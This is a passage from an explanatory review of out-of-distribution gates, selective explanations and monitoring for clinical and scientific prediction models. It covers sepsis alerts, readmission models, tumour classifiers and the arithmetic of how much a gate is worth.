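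Removing important features can shift a confident prediction further, though, and a model is often confident where its uncertainty is low. A 99% probability has log-odds of 4.6, and a 60% probability has log-odds of 0.4. If removing the important features brings both to 50%, the log-odds of the first fall more than ten times as far, even if both explanations are equally accurate.

In another test, the models were retrained on data with added columns of pure noise. SHAP attributed more of the prediction to the noise columns when uncertainty was high. This could be a fault in the explanation, but the model may have relied on noise in those cases. If so, SHAP was accurately describing a bad prediction, and withholding only the explanation would hide evidence that the prediction was bad.

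### Improving a poor explanation

Mikriukov and colleagues also propose sending uncertain cases to a slower, more thorough explanation method instead of withholding the explanation, but they tested only withholding. Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon had already tried something similar in *Selective Explanations* (2024), for explanations that are poor because they use little computation. Exact SHAP values for a model with 12 features require 2¹², or 4,096, runs of the model. A second model trained to estimate the values needs only one run, but some of its estimates are bad.

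Their method identifies the bad guesses in one of two ways. It either trains 20 versions of the guessing model and measures how much they disagree, or trains another network to predict the error. For the cases it flags, it runs a slower approximation and mixes the two explanations:

improved explanation = λ · cheap explanation + (1 − λ) · slower explanation

The weight λ comes from calibration cases with similar uncertainty. Every case still gets an explanation.

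The method was good at identifying inaccurate explanations. On a table of census records used to predict income, the average squared error of the fast explanations was 0.014, but it was below 0.003 for the half the method ranked as most reliable. On a table of news articles, the corresponding figures were 0.032 and 0.025. Mixing fast and slower explanations was also safer than using only the slower ones. On two of the four datasets, using the slower approximation alone increased the error, while the mixture still reduced it.

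This works because the error comes from using less computation. More computation can't fix the instability that Mikriukov and colleagues found in random forests, because their SHAP method for trees already calculates the values exactly, so the instability must come from the forest itself. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also measure error against full SHAP values, so an accurate explanation of a wrong prediction would count as a success.

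### Telling the user that the model lacks data

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a withheld explanation with a message that gives the reason. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system rejects the explanation and shows the user the message "This prediction has been made because the model lacks training". Otherwise, it shows a feature attribution where the known classes are well separated and a counterfactual where they overlap. The counterfactual here is the most similar training case with a different label.

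The experiments used three measures of uncertainty on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. One measures disagreement within a random forest. The other two measure the distance from the case to the centre of each class or to its nearest training cases, so they closely resemble distance-based OOD detectors. A large distance means that few training cases are similar, so a distance score fits a message about missing data well. Disagreement within a forest is less direct evidence that similar training cases are scarce.

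The evidence for choosing between counterfactuals and attributions is fairly broad. With the nearest-neighbour measure, counterfactuals on all ten tables were closer to the case being explained when classes overlapped more. There is much less evidence for rejection, because the curves show how many explanations each threshold would reject but not whether the rejected ones were worse. The only other evidence is the most uncertain case from each of two datasets: a glass sample far from the training data on the two features SHAP ranked highest, and a digit whose counterfactual makes little sense.

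Zhu and colleagues didn't test the message on users. Its wording is also slightly inaccurate, since a lack of training data is a reason to doubt a prediction but doesn't explain why the model made it. A doctor in Amsterdam might learn more from "the training data include no heart surgery patients", which a range rule could supply.

### Learning from people which explanations are poor

An explanation can be stable and still make no sense to the person reading it. In *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025) therefore train a small classifier, REX, on examples of good and poor explanations. REX estimates an explanation's quality from the feature attributions and measurements of their stability and faithfulness. If the estimate is too low, the system withholds both the explanation and the prediction.

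The first tests of REX used five datasets with simulated judgments. An explanation counted as good if it was in neither the least stable 10% nor the least faithful 10%, and its attributions followed a rule about which features should matter. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the AUROC (the probability that a good explanation scores higher than a poor one) ranged from 67% on breast cancer records to 99% on reoffending records.

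The 99% AUROC on the reoffending data came from an easy task. The plausibility rule required sex and race to both have an attribution of zero, and REX receives those attributions as inputs, so it only had to learn a simple check on them. When a language model judged plausibility instead, the AUROC on the same data was 70%.

A study with human raters gives a better idea of what to expect. Stradiotti and colleagues trained a model on 21,337 football shots to predict the probability of a goal from five features, such as the distance to the goal and to the nearest defender. They explained its predictions for 1,050 shots from the Italian league and recruited 175 people who watch and play football. Each person rated 30 explanations, so each explanation received five ratings. The ratings, from 1 to 5, measured how well an explanation matched the way the person would have explained the prediction.

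The researchers excluded 26 participants for reasons such as failing attention checks, then dropped the explanations on which the raters disagreed most. Of the 718 explanations left, they counted those with an average rating below 3 as poor. The table compares REX with four simpler gates.

| What the gate uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| REX | 64% |
| A model of human ratings, using the attributions alone | 53% |
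| How unusual the explanation is | 49% |
| The model's confidence in its prediction | 46% |
| How unusual the shot is | 39% |

The last row, from an ordinary nearest-neighbour detector, matters most for an OOD gate. Its figure is below 50%, which means people tended to prefer the explanations of unusual shots, so an OOD gate would have withheld slightly more of the explanations they liked. Perhaps many unusual shots are easy to explain, such as one from very far out that has almost no chance of scoring. All the shots came from top European leagues in the same season, so probably few were far outside the training data.

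REX was better than the alternatives, but 64% is still low. The figure would probably be lower in practice, because the study left out almost a third of the explanations, the ones people disagreed about. The ratings also measure people's agreement with the explanations, not accuracy. A doctor might approve of a plausible explanation for one of the Rotterdam model's wrong estimates, and a model that had learned something true but surprising could get poor ratings.

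### Refusing the explanation or the prediction

Stradiotti and colleagues refuse the prediction as well as the explanation because a bad explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer. An explanation that relies on irrelevant features may also be a sign that the model is right for the wrong reasons. However, they acknowledge that REX isn't designed to improve the accuracy of the remaining predictions, and their results don't show whether the refused predictions were any less accurate than the ones it kept.

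What to withhold should depend on why the explanation is unreliable. If only the perturbed copies are unusual, as in the earlier blood pressure example, only the explanation is in doubt. If the patient is unlike the training data, the prediction is in doubt as well. The prediction is also in doubt when the gate of Mikriukov and colleagues flags a case, because the variance it uses measures uncertainty in the prediction. Hiding only the explanation in such cases would remove a possible warning sign while still showing the uncertain prediction. Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest displaying the uncertainty next to the explanation, which avoids this problem.

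The choice also depends on what people do with a prediction that comes without an explanation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians on written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians decided whether each patient needed treatment for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. They assessed three cases without AI and then six with it. The model scored each disease from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar, which is close to what a doctor would see if a gate withheld only the explanation.

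One randomly chosen group saw every score, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the researchers replaced the wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". Because they knew the correct diagnoses, they could withhold every wrong score while hiding few correct ones, which no real gate could do. The table covers only decisions where the researchers judged the model's score harmful.

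| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Got treatment without needing it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Wrong scores lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 12 points even when shown without an explanation, so removing the explanation doesn't make a wrong prediction harmless. Withholding the score brought unnecessary treatment back to about its usual level, but the clinicians still missed more necessary treatments than they did without AI. Their overall accuracy was 55% when the score was withheld and 62% without AI, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

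The clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral was not an opinion about the diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues suggest either that some may still have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent, or that the scores still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, but by only 2 among those who had. That comparison was exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age and profession.

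A model with a single output, such as the Dutch readmission model, can't draw attention to other diseases in this way. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports an experiment in which the system showed either all of its output or none. People did best when they knew the system had deferred to them but couldn't see its prediction. This favours withholding an unreliable prediction over showing it with a warning, at least in the experiment's conservation task.

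None of these experiments compared the same prediction with and without its explanation, so they can't show how much the explanation itself adds to people's trust. A hospital could measure this with the approach of Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*. They define the value of showing a piece of information about a case x as

VoI(x) = r₀(x) − r₁(x)

where r₀ is the expected human error without the information and r₁ is the error with it. The best policy never shows information with a negative value, and if the budget is limited, it shows the most valuable information first. The same calculation could apply to an explanation, with r₀ as doctors' error when they see only the prediction.

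What people see when the system withholds something affects r₀. In the study of clinicians, the error rate was 50% with wrong scores, 45% with the deferral message and 38% without AI. The value of showing a wrong score is therefore −5 points relative to the deferral message and −12 points relative to no AI. Simulations that assume people who see a deferral message behave as if the AI weren't there would overstate the benefit of a gate.

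Giacchetta and colleagues estimate people's error rates with and without the information, using cases that different people judged each way. In two user studies, the learned policy did better than or about as well as letting people choose when to see the model's prediction, depending on the task. They suggest that people follow advice less often when it appears automatically than when they ask for it.

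Such estimates are least reliable for the cases an OOD gate is meant to stop. The method learns from past decisions, and a hospital that has never treated heart surgery patients has no record of how its doctors handle them with or without a risk score. The hospital could borrow written cases from another hospital, as the study of clinicians did with real patients' records, and randomly show its doctors the prediction with an explanation, the prediction alone, or a message that no prediction is available.

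## Evidence from hospitals and other places of use

Benchmarks measure how well a detector separates two groups of patients, but not how often a gate would stop a real case or whether the model would have been wrong about those cases. A hospital can find out by running a gate on stored records, by running it silently alongside a working model, or by letting it act on live predictions. Hospitals usually start with stored records because the outcomes are already known and a mistake by the gate harms nobody.

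### An intensive care product in three Dutch hospitals

Dam and colleagues studied a commercial readmission model called Pacmed Critical. Doctors in the three hospitals already use it when they consider a discharge, and each hospital has a version trained on its own data. The study used the stored records of 44,837 patients, so its detectors never influenced a discharge. The records also include what happened to each patient after discharge, which served as the ground truth.

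The researchers trained one autoencoder per hospital, and another on the combined records of the two teaching hospitals, Maasstad in Rotterdam and OLVG in Amsterdam. They then used the combined detector's scores to check whether the prediction models got worse as patients became more unusual. The teaching hospitals' models had a lower AUROC than the university hospital's own model, but their AUROC stayed fairly stable over most of the range of scores. The university hospital's model, which had trained on this kind of patient, got worse as the scores rose.

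Heart surgery probably explains this odd result. The university hospital's model ranked risk much better among its heart surgery patients than among its other patients, with an AUROC of 77.3% against 68.1%. When the researchers left out heart surgery patients, all the models performed about equally well at every score. The trend therefore seems to reflect the mix of patients at each score more than how unfamiliar those patients were.

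Every model performed worse on patients with OOD scores above the 99th percentile. A gate at that threshold would flag about 1% of patients, which hospitals could accept. But each test split had roughly 3,000 university hospital patients, so 1% is about 30 people, and at the hospital's average rate only about two of them would have died or returned. An AUROC based on so few outcomes is very uncertain. It also measures only ranking, so it can't show whether the predicted risks were too high.

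A more serious problem for anyone relying on a gate is that a model's predicted risks can be far off at another hospital even for a type of patient common in its training data. About half of OLVG's 19,417 patients had heart surgery, so a detector trained there has thousands of such patients to learn from. For OLVG's own heart surgery patients, the OLVG model predicted an average risk of 4.7%, close to the actual 4.3%. For the university hospital's heart surgery patients, it predicted 8.5%, while the actual rate was 2.2%. This is a larger overestimate than the Rotterdam model's 6.0%, although the Rotterdam model was trained without any heart surgery patients.

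Dam and colleagues suggest that the relation between a patient's condition and the risk of readmission may differ between hospitals. OLVG mostly uses minimally invasive surgery, and each hospital has its own strict protocol for admitting and discharging these patients. If the relation does differ, this is concept shift, which an OOD detector can't find. Recalibrating the model on local outcomes would then help more than a gate, and the researchers say any hospital should recalibrate a model from elsewhere before using it.

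The detectors were more useful for comparing hospitals. The researchers ran two hospitals' detectors on the same patients and correlated the scores, reasoning that detectors from hospitals with similar patients should rate the same people as unusual. On OLVG's patients, the correlation between the Rotterdam and OLVG detectors was only 0.48, but it rose to 0.87 without heart surgery patients. Before installing a model from elsewhere, a hospital could run the same comparison to learn which group of patients to check first.

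There is no sign that the detector was part of the product. Zadorozhny and colleagues, some of whom worked for Pacmed, had already called real-time OOD detection a crucial safety check in 2021. The product's trial record, reproduced in Veeva's *Evaluation of clinical implementation of machine learning based decision support*, lists real-time detection among the improvements to make during the pilot. In 2025, Dam and colleagues still described an alert for high scores as potentially valuable in a clinic.

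### Tumour classifiers with a confidence cut-off

Laboratories that classify tumours by DNA methylation, the chemical marks mentioned earlier, already apply Chow's rule as a simple gate. The classifier scores each known tumour type, and the laboratory accepts the top one only if its score is above a threshold such as 0.9.

*Enhancing Clinical Classifier Robustness with Deep Representation Learning Based OOD Detection* examines tumour types that are missing from the training data. Researchers at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital collected 33 clinical samples known to be outside the training data, all of which a classifier in clinical use had failed to classify correctly. A neural classifier scored 14 of them above the 0.9 cut-off, which would therefore have let through 14 confident wrong answers. Because the researchers chose samples that had already proved hard to classify, 14 in 33 is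 not the error rate for unfamiliar tumours in general.

The detector uses the classifier's internal features. For each known tumour type, it finds the main direction of the training samples' feature vectors. The further a new sample's vector is from the closest of these directions, the higher its OOD score. Trained on 65 classes of sarcoma and related samples, the detector separated them from brain tumours with an AUROC of 97.6%. Plain nearest neighbours did almost as well, at 97.4%.

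On the clinical samples, the false alarm rate depended on the type of chip used to measure the DNA. For the 27 samples from one chip, a threshold that caught at least 95% of them also flagged about 9% of ordinary sarcomas. For the six samples from a newer chip, the false alarm rate was 4%. The tumours that the detector accepted were closely related to known types and had similar genetic causes. Such near-OOD cases are the hardest to detect, though a wrong label may do less harm if the two tumours need similar treatment.

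The test used collected samples, and the detector had no effect on anyone's diagnosis. The researchers set the 95% threshold by looking at the OOD samples, which a laboratory can't do in advance. The paper doesn't report how many routine samples score below 0.9 and so remain unclassified, or how many more the detector would flag. A laboratory would need both numbers to plan for the extra work, since each flagged sample might need a specialist pathologist's review or further genetic tests.

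### A sepsis alert with a working gate

COMPOSER is a neural network that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours before doctors would otherwise suspect it. Its gate has acted on live predictions, which the Dutch and St. Jude detectors have not. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, describe the system and report tests on 515,720 patients from two American health systems.

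The model makes a new prediction every hour from vital signs, laboratory results and a few facts about the patient. Before each prediction, the gate compares a compressed version of the record with two reference sets, one from septic patients and one from non-septic patients. It measures similarity by the angle between the vectors and calculates a conformal p-value for each set. If either p-value is above 0.05, the gate passes the case to the predictor. If neither is, the system labels the case "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

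The table shows the share of hourly records that the gate refused, as a range over three groups of patients in each type of unit.

| Unit | Non-septic hours refused | Septic hours refused |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency department | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

These rates are much higher than expected from the 0.05 setting. If the non-septic reference set were a random sample of ordinary hours, only about 5% of new ordinary hours should fall below the limit, and some of those would still pass because they resemble the septic set. But the researchers chose the reference sets through a search that took into account how much data each record was missing and how badly the model had predicted it. The reference sets don't represent ordinary hours, so the conformal bound doesn't apply. The gate refuses many records just because they are incomplete.

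Rejecting incomplete records can be sensible. Shashikumar and colleagues point out that a patient with many missing measurements may get a low risk score, which could give staff a false sense of security. But because incomplete records are rejected, a hospital can't infer the flag rate from the detector's setting and has to measure it on its own patients.

The refusals do less harm because the model runs again every hour. At a refusal rate of 26%, a non-septic patient in intensive care would have no score for about six hours a day. But in the typical group of patients, the gate refused every septic hour for only 1.1% of those who developed sepsis. If a doctor consults the Dutch readmission model only once, on the day of discharge, a refusal leaves the patient without a score.

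The flag rates don't show whether the refused predictions would have been wrong. The closest evidence is a comparison with a plain neural network without a gate. In the second health system's intensive care units, the plain network raised 0.296 false alarms per patient per hour and COMPOSER raised 0.043, a reduction of about 85%. In a unit with 20 patients, false alarms would fall from about six an hour to fewer than one.

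The gate can't account for the whole reduction, because COMPOSER also differs from the plain network in other ways, such as giving less weight to old measurements. The size of the reduction is also doubtful. The share of alarms that were correct hardly changed, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. If false alarms fell by 85% and that share stayed about the same, correct alarms must have fallen by nearly as much. But COMPOSER identified 79% of septic hours, so the plain network can't have raised six times as many correct alarms. The figures are probably based on different ways of counting alarms.

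Even a gate that refused hours at random would reduce false alarms, because a refused prediction can't trigger an alarm, but it would lose true alarms at the same rate. The better evidence for COMPOSER's gate is that it refused non-septic hours about twice as often as septic ones. The researchers designed the reference sets with this difference in mind, since a missed case of sepsis is worse than a false alarm.

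### What happened when the sepsis model went live

UC San Diego Health turned on the sepsis prediction model COMPOSER in two emergency departments in December 2022. It had first run the model silently while physicians reviewed the output in real time and the developers adjusted the model. Once live, COMPOSER sent alerts to nurses, who could tell a doctor, record that treatment was already under way, or record that they didn't suspect an infection. In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared 1,152 patients with sepsis from the five months after launch with 5,065 from the two years before it.

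In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 9.5% after COMPOSER's launch. Without COMPOSER, it would have been 11.4% (95% interval 9.8% to 13.0%), according to a statistical model that accounted for the season, the patients' other illnesses and how busy the departments were. The difference of 1.9 percentage points corresponds to about 22 fewer deaths. The unadjusted fall was smaller, from 10.3% to 9.5%, so much of the estimated benefit depends on the prediction that mortality would otherwise have risen. Only one of the two departments showed a significant decrease, and the study had no comparison group from the same months.

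Even if COMPOSER saved lives, the result can't show how much the gate contributed, because Boussina and colleagues evaluated the whole system. They didn't compare versions with and without the gate or report how often the gate raised a flag in live use. They report a modest number of alerts, about 235 a month, or fewer than two per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without responding. Having few false alarms may have helped keep their attention, but the study didn't test that.

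It is also unclear how staff using the live system should interpret a refusal. An alert appears only when the risk score is above a threshold, so neither a refused case nor a low-risk one triggers an alert. Shashikumar and colleagues noted in 2021 that it wasn't obvious how staff should treat the two differently. They suggested separating refusals with many missing values from the rest, so that the system could recommend further laboratory tests. They also suggested that a rise in the weekly refusal rate could prompt a hospital to update the model.

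A later version of COMPOSER shows how many errors remain after an OOD gate. In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) kept the gate and added a language model that reads the clinical notes when the risk score is borderline. They tested it on 754 emergency visits in May and June 2024. The share of alarms that were correct rose from about 25% with COMPOSER alone to 58% with the language model, and the system still caught 71% of the sepsis cases. Many of the false alarms had therefore come from patients whom the gate accepted but whose measurements were ambiguous. An OOD gate isn't meant to reject such patients, and using more information about them helped more than rejecting them would have.

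Some of the "false" alarms may also have been useful. The researchers define sepsis by a rise in an organ failure score plus orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, so whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends partly on what doctors suspected at the time. When two clinicians reviewed 50 false alarms from the new version, they agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection.

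### Monitoring a stream of cases

In addition to the gate, the San Diego team uses a dashboard that tracks the median of every input and shows whether it stays within limits based on the training data. The team also regularly checks the model's sensitivity and the share of its alarms that are correct. If performance falls below a set level, a plan agreed in advance triggers retraining. Retraining hadn't been necessary when Boussina and colleagues wrote their report.

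Factories have used similar control charts for decades. In Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024), *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, scientists mostly from the US Food and Drug Administration applied two of them to medical images. The simpler chart flags an image, or a day's average, if its score is more than three standard deviations from the training mean. The other, called CUSUM, adds up small deviations over time. For a score that rises when images become unusual, it calculates

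S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − μ − k)

where x_i is the average score on day i, μ is the expected average and k is an allowance for normal variation. It raises an alarm when S_i exceeds a limit h. Common choices are half a standard deviation for k and four for h. Suppose the daily average rises by one standard deviation and stays there. The simple chart never raises an alarm, because each day is well within its limits. CUSUM adds half a standard deviation every day and passes its limit on the ninth day.

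Zamzmi and colleagues first tested the simple chart on individual images. The table gives the best version for each task.

| Ordinary images | OOD images | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT slices from one angle | CT slices from other angles | 98.5% | 11.6% |
| Chest X-rays | Other types of medical image | 98.4% | 0.9% |
| Adults' chest X-rays | Children's chest X-rays | 85.4% | 14.9% |
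| Chest X-rays from one collection | Chest X-rays from another | 85.2% | 17.4% |

For normally distributed scores, limits of three standard deviations should flag about 0.3% of ordinary images. Three of the four false alarm rates are far higher, so either the scores weren't normally distributed or they differed between the training and test images. Setting the threshold on a calibration set would avoid the need to assume a normal distribution. There would also be too many false alarms for a busy department to handle. If 4 of 100 X-rays a day showed children, the gate would flag about three of them, along with 14 X-rays of adults.

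The researchers then simulated 60 days with 100 images each. In the first month, at most 1% of the images were OOD, and in the second month the share rose to between 2% and 5%, depending on the task. CUSUM detected the wrong CT angles after two days and the wrong types of image on the first day. The simple chart of daily averages did worse, because three or four unusual images hardly change the average of 100 images. CUSUM also detected children's X-rays within a day of their arrival, but it had raised false alarms before then.

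These streams were artificial, with a sudden change on a known date, and no hospital acted on the alarms. The simulations also don't show that a batch monitor can catch something a gate would miss. The gate had already detected more than 98% of the images taken from the wrong angle or of the wrong type, checking them one at a time, so a hospital that counted the flags each day would have noticed the increase. An alarm on the chart shows only that something has changed. Zamzmi and colleagues warn that even the alarm for children's X-rays might have had another cause, such as a different hospital or machine.

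### Shifts that no single case reveals

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, give a clearer example of a change that can be detected only in a batch of cases. They trained a model on two independent features, with an outcome that was roughly their product. In the new data, each feature had the same distribution, but the two had a correlation of 0.2. No individual case looks odd after such a change, so a gate using the Mahalanobis distance, with a threshold that flags 5% of the original cases, would flag only slightly more than 5% of the new ones.

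Their method compares feature attributions, such as SHAP values, instead of inputs. It trains a classifier to distinguish the attributions for held-out training cases from those for new cases. If the classifier's AUROC is close to 50%, the prediction model is using the features in the same way as before. In this example, with 50,000 cases in each group, separate tests on each feature found no difference, while the same tests on the SHAP values found a very clear one.

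A well-trained model would still have been accurate, because the outcome depended on the two features in the same way as before. An explanation shift is a reason to investigate, but a hospital that stopped using a model each time one appeared would lose many good predictions.

The method doesn't detect changes in features that the model doesn't use. When the researchers shifted a column of pure noise, tests on the inputs raised an alarm but the attributions stayed the same. This avoids false alarms, but it has the same drawback as OutPro, because a monitor for the Rotterdam model would miss changes in the heart surgery column.

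On real data, the advantage over simpler monitors mostly disappeared. Mougan and colleagues trained income models without one ethnic group, then gradually added people from that group to the new data. The explanation monitor's score had a correlation of 0.98 with the group's share of the new data, while an ordinary test on the inputs reached 0.99. The explanation monitor may still be useful because it shows which features are behind a change. When the researchers applied a model trained in California to Puerto Rico, the monitor pointed to place of birth. Two of the researchers work for Schufa, a German credit agency, but the tests used public data on income and employment, so the results are not evidence about live lending decisions.

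Monitoring inputs or explanations cannot reveal pure concept shift, as Mougan and colleagues acknowledge, because the model keeps making the same predictions from the same inputs in the same way. A hospital can detect it only by comparing predictions with outcomes, as the San Diego team does. The outcomes for a readmission model are known after a week, but those for a model that predicts five-year survival would come too late to be much help.

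### Gates in engineering and scientific software

Some software developers already supply gates with their models. PhysicsNeMo, a toolkit from the chip maker NVIDIA, is for building models that replace slow physics simulations, such as those of airflow around a car. Its documentation, *Guardrails*, describes two OOD detectors, both still labelled experimental.

The first checks a three-dimensional shape before the model runs. It reduces the shape to 22 numbers, including its size, position and surface area, and estimates how common that combination is in the training data. In the example settings, a shape that scores below the 99th percentile of the training scores is accepted, one between the 99th and 99.9th gets a warning, and one above that is rejected. The numbers depend on scale and position by design, so the detector can flag a car drawn in the wrong units or facing the wrong way.

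The percentiles are less precise than they look. With 500 training shapes, the 99.9th percentile is almost the same as the highest training score, so the detector rejects only shapes more unusual than nearly all the training shapes. It also calculates the percentiles on those same shapes rather than a separate calibration set, so it may reject more than 0.1% of new but ordinary shapes.

The second detector works inside the model. It combines a range check on general settings, such as the speed of the incoming air, with a nearest-neighbour distance on the model's internal description of the shape. The default threshold is one and a half times the 99th percentile of the distances among the training shapes. If a case's distance exceeds this threshold, the software prints a warning, but the model still returns its prediction. An engineer checking a few designs would probably see the warning,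 but it could easily go unread in an automated search through thousands.

NVIDIA gives no error rates for flagged and accepted shapes. Unlike doctors, engineers can measure them by running the full simulation on a sample of both. Once a prediction is made, the toolkit can also measure how far the predicted flow violates physical laws such as the conservation of mass. This can expose a bad prediction even when the shape resembles those in the training data. No comparable check exists for a patient's predicted risk of death, since any value between 0% and 100% is possible.

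Regulators ask for a similar limit on models that predict whether a chemical is toxic. Developers have to define a domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which the predictions are meant to hold. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* sets the same kind of limit on its brain-imaging predictor and justifies it on the same grounds, that developers can promise a certain accuracy within known limits.

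Such a promise covers only predictions inside the boundary. Predictions outside it may still be good, as they were for one of the brain-imaging models and in many of the *MOOD* tests on materials. If a developer reports the errors on both sides of the boundary, a regulator can judge whether it is in the right place.

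## Whether a gate makes the whole system safer

OOD cases are usually rare, so a gate can detect most of them and still be wrong about most of the cases it flags. Suppose a model receives 100,000 cases a year, 1 in 200 is OOD, and the gate flags 80% of the OOD cases and 5% of the others. It would flag 400 OOD cases and 4,975 others, so about 93% of its flags would be false alarms.

| | OOD | ID | Total |
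|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 | 4,975 | 5,375 |
| Passed | 100 | 94,525 | 94,625 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Only 7.4% of flagged cases are OOD. The gate still does some good, because OOD cases now make up about 1 in 950 of the cases it passes. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 0.4%.

The share of flags that are correct is called precision. If π is the share of cases that are OOD, d the detection rate and a the false alarm rate, then

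precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

*Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) applies this formula to detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector would have a precision of 57%. An ensemble of detectors would have a precision of 13%, because its false alarm rate is 9.4 times as high.

Precision also depends on the share of cases that are OOD, which varies from place to place. If 10% of the cases in the example were OOD, the same gate would have a precision of 64%. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a detector with an average precision of 95.5% in two pools where the target made up 100% and 82% of cases. In a third pool, where the target made up 10.5%, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted.

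A hospital rarely knows π, and counting flags is a poor way to estimate it. If the true false alarm rate were 5.4% instead of 5%, 100,000 ordinary cases would produce 5,400 flags, slightly more than in the example, even with no OOD cases.

### What a gate is worth

Even a gate with low precision can be worth having if each catch prevents serious harm and each false alarm costs little. A simple formula compares the two:

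net benefit = D · (m_OOD − b_OOD) + F · (m_ID − b_ID) − c · (D + F)

D is the number of OOD cases the gate flags, and F is the number of false alarms. For each of these two groups, m is the average harm when people use the model's prediction, and b is the average harm when they use the fallback, such as a doctor deciding without a risk score. The burden of one referral is c, measured in the same units as the harm.

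Suppose each wrong decision counts as one harm. Suppose also that doctors who see the model's prediction decide wrongly for 30% of the flagged OOD patients and 10% of the flagged ordinary ones, while doctors who don't see it decide wrongly for 15% of both groups. The gate then prevents 400 × 0.15, or 60, wrong decisions among the OOD patients and causes 4,975 × 0.05, or about 249, among the ordinary ones. It makes the hospital less safe even if referrals are free. At the same detection rate, the gate would do more good than harm only if the false alarm rate were below about 1.2%.

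A better fallback changes the result. If doctors without the model are wrong for only 10% of each group, the gate prevents 80 wrong decisions and causes none. The gate is worth having if the hospital would accept 67 referrals to prevent one wrong decision. The brain-imaging predictor described earlier has an even better fallback, the full simulation.

The hospital should measure these averages on flagged cases. Ordinary patients with high OOD scores are often rare cases, so the model may do worse on them than on ordinary patients overall. The hospital should also measure the fallback under real conditions. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians who saw a deferral message missed more necessary treatments than clinicians without AI.

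A designer can also build penalties into the gate. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) uses one penalty for answering a difficult ID case and another for answering an OOD case. In a synthetic example, raising the OOD penalty shifted the gate towards refusing OOD cases and improved its AUROC.

### Detecting errors instead of unusual inputs

In the formula, an input being OOD matters only if the model does worse on it than the fallback would. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues therefore argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) that researchers should judge a gate by whether it catches the model's errors. They call the inputs that a model gets right its scope, and the task of rejecting all others out-of-model-scope detection.

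Part of their case is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. They brightened the photographs in a test set step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. At the second level the images clearly differ from the training data, but the classifier still gets four in five right, so a gate that rejected them all would discard many correct predictions.

The researchers also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which they could do because they knew which images were OOD. They tested it with two networks and 27 OOD sets, which contained unknown classes, altered images or images designed to fool the network. With unknown classes, the detector caught less than 93% of the classifier's errors in the median test, because the classifier also failed on in-distribution images. It did worse on the other two kinds of OOD image, where it also rejected many correct predictions.

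The 93% figure makes the detector look better than it is, because OOD images made up a large part of the test data. If the 30% error rate applied to all OOD patients in the hospital example and the 10% rate to all ordinary patients, the OOD patients would account for 150 errors and the ordinary patients for 9,950. A perfect OOD gate would then catch 1.5% of all errors.

A gate need not try to catch the other 98.5%. Many errors on ordinary patients happen because outcomes depend partly on chance, and a doctor may do no better. An error detector that refused all such patients would leave the hospital to decide its hardest cases without making those decisions any more accurate.

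Errors are also harder to detect in risk models than in image classifiers, because a patient's survival doesn't show that a 6% predicted risk of death was wrong. The Rotterdam model's overestimate showed up only across a whole group of heart surgery patients. To check a risk model, a hospital has to compare predicted and actual rates among the flagged patients, which takes many more cases than checking labels on photographs.

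Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, reached a similar conclusion separately. They point out that a detector scores better on the usual OOD test for accepting ID images that the classifier gets wrong. They prefer to measure the error rate among accepted cases, averaged over all possible thresholds. When they compared methods from several research fields by this measure, the plain softmax baseline did best overall.

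Distance can still help catch errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did poorly at error detection, but combining the two kinds of score can work well. In *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, Shin and Kim (2026) added a nearest-neighbour distance to softmax confidence, with a weight tuned only on ID images. Across five networks, the combination matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 tests on shifted images. The gains were largest where confidence alone worked badly. A distance can respond to a change in the features that leaves the logits, and therefore softmax confidence, the same.

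### Errors on inputs nobody has seen

The main reply to Guérin and colleagues is that developers can't learn in advance what errors on a new kind of input will look like. The Rotterdam hospital, for example, had no record of its model failing on heart surgery patients. An error detector built on its past cases could easily classify a confident prediction for such a patient as reliable. An OOD detector doesn't need examples of failure because it only has to detect that the patient is different.

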